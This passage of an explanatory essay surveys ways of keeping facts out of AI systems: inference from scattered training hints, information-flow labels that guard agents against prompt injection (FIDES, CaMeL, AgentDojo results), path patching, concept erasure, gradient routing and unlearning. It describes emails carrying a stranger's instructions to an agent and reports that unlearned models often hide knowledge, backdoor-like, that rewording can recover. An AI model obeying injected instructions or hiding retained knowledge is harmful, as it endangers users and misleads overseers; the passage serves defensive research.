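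*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models combine evidence like this during training. In one experiment, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, each giving the approximate distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so no single example identified the coded city. One distance only places it on a circle around a known city, but several distances fix its position, and a model that has also learned some geography can then name it.

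The researchers repeated the training ten times with different code names. When asked what city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the training data mentioned neither food nor countries. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. A model without this training essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, which suggests that the trained models worked out the cities during training rather than when asked.

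Another experiment trained models on examples that each contained a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The probabilities the trained models assigned were enough to identify which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but results varied a lot, and the models often failed on more complicated patterns. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece facts together like this in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. They added that ordinary training text is more varied than their special datasets, which could make such inferences harder or easier. The later *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models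 can also describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it, and that they absorb more from sources that other training data have shown to be reliable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on the much stronger models of 2026, so the size of the problem today is unknown, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a reason to expect that it has grown.

These findings are compatible with the success of *Deep Ignorance*. A broad filter removes much of the surrounding evidence along with the subject, and the paper's models, at 6.9 billion parameters, are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text can teach a subject without containing it, but their filter still worked well. Hiding one fact is harder when the model has to keep learning about everything connected to it. A developer could remove every document that names the city behind a code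 name and still leave thousands of distances from which a model could infer it. Removing the distances too would take away geography the model is meant to learn, just as banning every proxy for the basement meant losing the smoke alarm.

### Labelling what an agent reads

Some data can't be filtered before training because the system reads them only when it is in use. An AI agent, a language model that can call tools, may read a customer's email and then send a message or make a payment. The email might contain a stranger's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, limits what such text can influence. Because engineers built the program that moves the data, they don't have to estimate the pathways from a survey.

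Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a design from Microsoft called FIDES. Each piece of data carries two labels. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When the program combines data, the result takes the stricter label in each case:

- It is trusted only if every part is trusted.
- Somebody may read it only if they may read every part. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

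Any part of a language model's context can influence its output, so by default the output takes the labels of the whole context. Ordinary code, not the model, checks these labels before each tool call. One rule blocks an important action, such as a payment, unless the decision and its details come from trusted data. Another blocks sending data to anyone who isn't on that data's list of readers. Developers can apply either rule or both, depending on the tool.

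On its own, this scheme soon stops an agent from acting, because one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and shows the main model only their names. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails to send to a colleague. The main model passes the variable containing the emails to a second model, which has no tools. The program stores the second model's summary in another variable, which the main model passes to the messaging tool. The main model never reads the emails, so they can't affect its decision to send a message, though they can still affect what the message contains.

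Some tasks depend on the content of the data, such as adding a meeting to the calendar only if an email contains a request for one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no and show that answer to the main model. A single bit can hardly carry a stranger's instructions, so the designer may allow the agent to act on it.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A second model, again without tools, extracts values such as a name or an address. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks this record and allows or refuses the call.

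Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their system translates the plan into a diagram of every step it could take, then searches the diagram for violations, such as steps that could isolate a computer from the network without approval. If it finds a violation, it sends that sequence of steps back to the model for repair. The diagram includes some sequences that could never occur, so the check may also reject safe plans.

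### How many tasks still succeed?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
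| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks and variables reduced average completion across the four areas from about 84% to 50%, but they stopped every attack that broke the policy. The agent without checks carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks.

Many of the failures are deliberate. For example, a banking task may require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The labels don't distinguish genuine bills from fraudulent ones, so the policy blocks both. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls, and a stronger model, o1, did better.

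A person can also approve an action that the policy would refuse. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a planner that is given the labels and policies and tries to avoid violations. With o3-mini and no human approvals, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every important action. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each job separately.

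With another model, o4-mini, and unlimited approvals, the new planner completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total. FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. These agents can complete most of the benchmark's tasks if people handle the approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues assume that those people judge correctly, but warn that frequent requests make users careless.

### What the labels don't capture

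For the household assistant, a designer could label the delivery records "basement" and block anything with that label from the part that makes offers, while still letting the smoke alarm use it. Software can also handle a recanting witness, because the program can pass the data to one tool and a blank to another. But the label covers the whole record, including the neighbour's order, so this cut is closer to removing D than to replacing it with D(0).

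The guarantee is also weaker than a ban on influence. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which requires that, for a fixed sequence of actions, secret data make no difference to what those actions reveal. This doesn't cover the secret's influence on which actions the agent chooses. For example, the assistant might read the records and switch on a ventilation fan in houses with solvents. The command contains nothing from the records, but a guest who hears the fan learns something about the basement.

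The stronger property, non-interference, would require everything the guest can observe to be the same whatever the secret is, so that Y(1) = Y(0) for visible outputs. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would practically forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. CaMeL's plans use a subset of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features of that language, such as the way errors redirect a program, prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

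Allowing yes-or-no answers works better when the goal is to prevent prompt injection than when it is to enforce exclusions, because one bit is too little to carry a stranger's instructions but enough to reveal whether the basement contains solvents.

Above all, labels record where data came from, which may have little to do with what someone can infer from the data. A smoke reading is labeled as coming from the sensor, but in the linear house it reveals the solvents 97.7% of the time. The owner's furniture videos have no basement label either, because no data passed from the basement to the videos. These connections arose in the house before the program attached any labels. The main model may also have learned from its training text that furniture restorers keep solvents, which the labels don't cover.

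*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes softer labels that measure how much information an output carries about labelled data. It also describes controlled exceptions, which permit specified releases of sensitive information. An owner could use an exception to send basement data to the fire alarm and a soft label to limit how much of it reaches the guests. But somebody still has to label the original data. To label the smoke reading according to what it reveals about the basement, the designer would have to know how often solvents set off the sensor, which requires a causal model of the house as well as the software.

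## Can a pathway be cut inside a trained network?

In the house example, we know what the variables mean but usually have to estimate the equations that connect them. The developer of a trained network has every equation, can set any internal value and can rerun the network from the same starting point. With enough computing power, they can therefore calculate the effect along an internal pathway exactly. But the internal values aren't labelled, so the developer has to find out which ones carry the excluded fact, such as whether there are solvents in the basement.

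### Patching one route through a network

Activation patching measures how much one internal value affects a network's output. A researcher runs the network on one input, then runs it again on the same input with that value replaced by the one it takes on a different input. The change in the output is the natural indirect effect through that value. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended this from single values to any set of routes through a network, and showed that the result is Pearl's path-specific effect in a system without noise.

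Take a network with two layers, each of which adds its result to its input. The network's input x is 1 if the delivery records list solvents and 0 if not. The first layer doubles x, so the running total is A = x + 2x. The second layer squares A, so the output is Y = A + A². Suppose we want to block only the route through both layers.

| What behaves as if x were 0 | Output when x = 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 9 = 12 |
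| The first layer, for everything that uses it | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The second layer | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Only the route through both layers | 3 + 1 = 4 |

In the last row, A has to be 3 when it goes straight to the output and 1 when it enters the second layer, which makes it a recanting witness. No experiment on a patient or a house could give A both values at once, but in a network we can calculate A twice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this by giving every route its own copy of the input.

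The choice of baseline still matters. Blocking this route lowers the output by 8, but opening it alone in a run where x is otherwise 0 adds only 4. An unrealistic baseline can also itself distort the output. The language model GPT-2 small usually completes "The organization estimates that 40-" with another number. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fed one of its attention heads (components that move information between words) a version of the prompt corrupted with noise, the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. It fell only to 88.0% when they fed the head a different number instead. Setting a value to zero or noise is therefore a poor substitute for setting it to what it would have been without solvents.

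Even a simple behaviour can use more routes than its standard explanation suggests. For example, language models tend to continue a repeated phrase the way it continued before. In the simplest account, one attention head records which word came before each word, and a later head uses this to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer model by feeding unrelated text into every other route through the copying heads. The account explained 28.2% of those heads' effect. They had to add routes over several rounds to reach 73.5%, partly because one head also promoted words just for having appeared earlier. A designer who used the original account to decide what to cut would have left many of the working routes open.

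### Testing an agent from outside

An analyst can also measure which pathway an agent relies on without looking inside it. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) placed two agents in a simulated room with a key, a door and a reward behind the door. Agent A had trained with the door sometimes open and sometimes closed. Agent B had trained only with closed doors and always fetched the key. Both got the reward at least 97% of the time, so an analyst couldn't tell them apart by success rate alone.

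The researchers set the door themselves and estimated the effect that runs from the door, through the key, to the reward. For each state of the door, d, they calculated

Σₘ P(reward | key status set to m) × P(key status m | door set to d).

Agent A took the key 99.8% of the time when the door was closed and 51.3% when it was open. It got the reward 97.9% of the time when it had the key and 49.7% when it didn't. The formula gives 0.978 for a closed door and 0.744 for an open one, so the effect is about 0.23. For agent B the effect is 0.001, because B ignores the door when it decides whether to fetch the key.

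The 0.744 is a different quantity from agent A's success rate with an open door, which was 99.5%. The formula calculates the key's value by averaging over open and closed doors, although the key is useless when the door is open. If we hold the door closed for every purpose except the agent's decision about the key, the effect is roughly 0.47. If we hold it open in the same way, the effect is close to zero. The test shows that A uses the pathway and B doesn't, but the size of the effect depends on which door state we use as the baseline, and the researchers averaged over both.

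Later work has mostly looked inside the network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits directly through a model's neurons. Researchers had often used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activity into more readable parts, but Arora and colleagues found that neurons gave equally sparse descriptions.

A circuit that looks convincing can still be spurious. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The patching arithmetic is just as exact in a random network, so the error lies in how researchers interpret the components.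 Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

A common way to remove information about the solvents from the assistant's internal activity while it runs is to collect activations for houses with and without solvents, find the direction in which the two groups differ, and subtract the component along that direction from every new activation. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) also describes an older approach, which trains a network against an opponent that tries to predict the concept from the network's activations.

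Subtracting a direction removes only the information that a linear rule can use. Suppose two internal values are (1, 0) or (0, 1) in houses with solvents and (0, 0) or (1, 1) in houses without, with each pair equally likely within its group. Both groups average (½, ½), so there is no difference to subtract. The next layer can still identify every house with solvents by checking whether the two values differ. An opponent that can learn this check would detect the remaining information, but training against it protects only against checks that opponent can learn.

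Another drawback of erasure is that it changes the activation for every component that reads it, so the fire alarm loses the information along with the part that offers paint thinner. Path patching could give the fire alarm the real value and the other part a blank, provided the designer knew where each one reads the activation.

### Confining what the network learns

Developers can also decide in advance where a network will store something. Shilov and colleagues reserved part of a network for Spanish and deleted that part after training, with a variant of a method called gradient routing. During training, a network adjusts its weights using correction signals, called gradients, that travel backwards from its errors. In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues block some of these signals for chosen data, so that text about the excluded subject adjusts only the reserved region. The blocking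 does not itself change the network's forward calculation during training.

In a small demonstration by Cloud and colleagues, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, which means those 16 numbers held little information about these digits.

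They then trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. Deleting the reserved region removed more than filtering out the labelled stories when they labelled only some of these stories, but filtering held up best against retraining when they labelled all of them. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

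In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed only 20 words related to virology. They then deleted the region, repaired the model briefly on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on virology, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement hardly changed the virology figure.

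Cloud and colleagues attribute this spread to what they call absorption. Once the reserved region has learned something useful about a subject, it also helps to predict unlabelled text on that subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. This could help with exclusions, since nobody can label every document that hints at a fact. But absorption can also extend to related subjects. When the researchers routed the word "California" to a single internal value, that value also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

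Knowledge removed in this way returns slowly. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens, as many as for a model whose training data had been strictly filtered. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million.

Both methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start instead from a finished model in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. The model contains many subnetworks, called "experts", and only a few of them process each token. The researchers add new experts, train the model to send text about hazardous subjects to them, and delete them before release. Authorised users can keep the full version. The original Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.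 The table compares the altered model with the best of nine unlearning methods.

| | Before further training | After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best unlearning method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Removable experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts that all subjects share, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light round of ordinary unlearning. None of these experiments dealt with a single fact that a model could infer from scattered hints, which is the problem the owner of the basement would face.

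### Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes the weights of a model that already has knowledge of a subject. One method trains the model to make larger errors on text about that subject. Another, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activity on such text towards a random direction, while keeping its activity on other text the same.

Low test scores after unlearning are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. According to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026), the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers instead of asking it to pick a multiple-choice letter. In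 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

Shone and Dunlap found that the methods that generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that a particular kind of input triggers. Text about the subject disrupted the model's calculations. Such a model has to detect the subject to fail at it, so it doesn't satisfy a ban on representing it.

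In an earlier experiment that 凤凰网 also describes, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining can't have supplied the tested facts, so the models must still have contained them after unlearning.

Researchers can sometimes recover seemingly forgotten information from a model without retraining it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but reworded questions and strategic prompts could still bring it out. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study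 Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). In the case of the basement owner, a guest might get the answer by rewording the question.

### Is the knowledge in one place?

All these cuts are easier if a network keeps a fact in a few components that do little else. Many researchers had doubted this because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that these researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A neuron that appears to mix unrelated things has usually expanded from one idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

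That would make it easier to read what a neuron does, but a neuron with a single function may share it with many others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, agree that neurons are readable. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly stood for related concepts and also served other facts. One of them supplies the name "John" both when the model recalls who wrote one of the Gospels and when it recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Deleting that neuron to remove one fact could damage the other.

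Pathways may be harder to cut precisely in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These figures are for predictions in general, and a single fact may depend on far fewer neurons.

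Networks also recall a fact in several ways at once. *Summing Up The Facts* (2024) studied prompts about facts such as which country the Colosseum is in. Some attention heads supply things associated with the Colosseum, others supply countries, and others respond to both. The model adds up these contributions, all of which support "Italy", so removing one may leave the answer unchanged.

Because of this redundancy, a test that patches one component at a time can miss components that matter. Suppose five components each detect solvents and the assistant follows the majority. Patching any one of them changes nothing, so a designer would wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a similar vote to explain that their measure shows whether a set of routes is sufficient for a behaviour, but not whether the set is complete, which it must be for an exclusion.

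Some components do little until others are disabled. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence received something. They found backup heads that normally did little but supplied the name when the researchers disabled the heads that usually supply it. A list of routes that matter in the intact network would omit these backups, so a designer has to search again after every cut.

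### Does an internal cut satisfy the owner's rule?

The owner's rule is about the basement, but a network contains only the assistant's response to its inputs. To block K → D → Y exactly, the designer has to feed the forbidden routes the records this household would have had without solvents. If the actual records list four orders, path patching can send "one order" along any internal route, but the designer needs a causal model of the house to work out that there would have been one. Errors in that model, such as a missing arrow from deliveries to the smoke sensor, carry over into the patch.

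An internal cut can block a forbidden use of an input that the system still needs for something else. The assistant that lost its delivery records learned to score each house at S + 6H, where H is its estimate, from smoke alone, of the probability that the house has solvents. The designer can't remove the smoke reading without disabling the alarm, but can set H to 0 where it enters the score. The score is then S, and the effect of solvents falls back from 7.6 points to the permitted 2. If the network calculates the estimate in two places and each adds 3H, blocking only one leaves 2.8 points of the forbidden effect.

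But H is a belief about the basement and can be wrong. Suppose a house has no solvents and burnt toast pushes the smoke reading to 2. H is then close to 1, and the internal cut lowers the score by about 6 points. The owner's rule, as stated, requires no change here, because K already has its baseline value. The internal cut therefore enforces a different exclusion, which stops the assistant from acting on its guesses about solvents, right or wrong. This owner would probably prefer it, since an offer of thinner in front of guests is embarrassing even if the house has no solvents.

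To enforce either version, the designer needs to know which internal values stand for which variable in the rule. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point to a test for such mappings called the interchange intervention, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. The designer would run the assistant on a smoky house, replace the internal values thought to represent H with those from a house with clean air, and check the result against the causal model. If the mapping is right, the score should fall by six times the change in H, and anything that depends on smoke alone should stay the same. The results should also match the causal model for every other pair of houses the assistant might encounter.

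A designer can test only some of those pairs, and path patching does not support conclusions about inputs unlike those tested. A route that the network uses only on rare inputs may also barely affect the average, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest measuring the largest unexplained effect where rare failures matter. By 2023 they had used path patching on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

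The information may also leave the network and come back. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues showed agents a sign at the start of a corridor that told them which way to turn at the end. One agent had no internal memory but still turned the right way at least 97% of the time. The researchers suspected that it was using its position in the corridor as a reminder, so they pushed it to the opposite wall partway along. Its success rate fell to 10.7% for one sign and 0.4% for the other, while an agent with internal memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Searching the memoryless network for a stored copy of the sign would have failed, because the agent stored that information in its position in the corridor. If an assistant can switch on lights and leave notes, its designer has to trace pathways through the house as well as the network.
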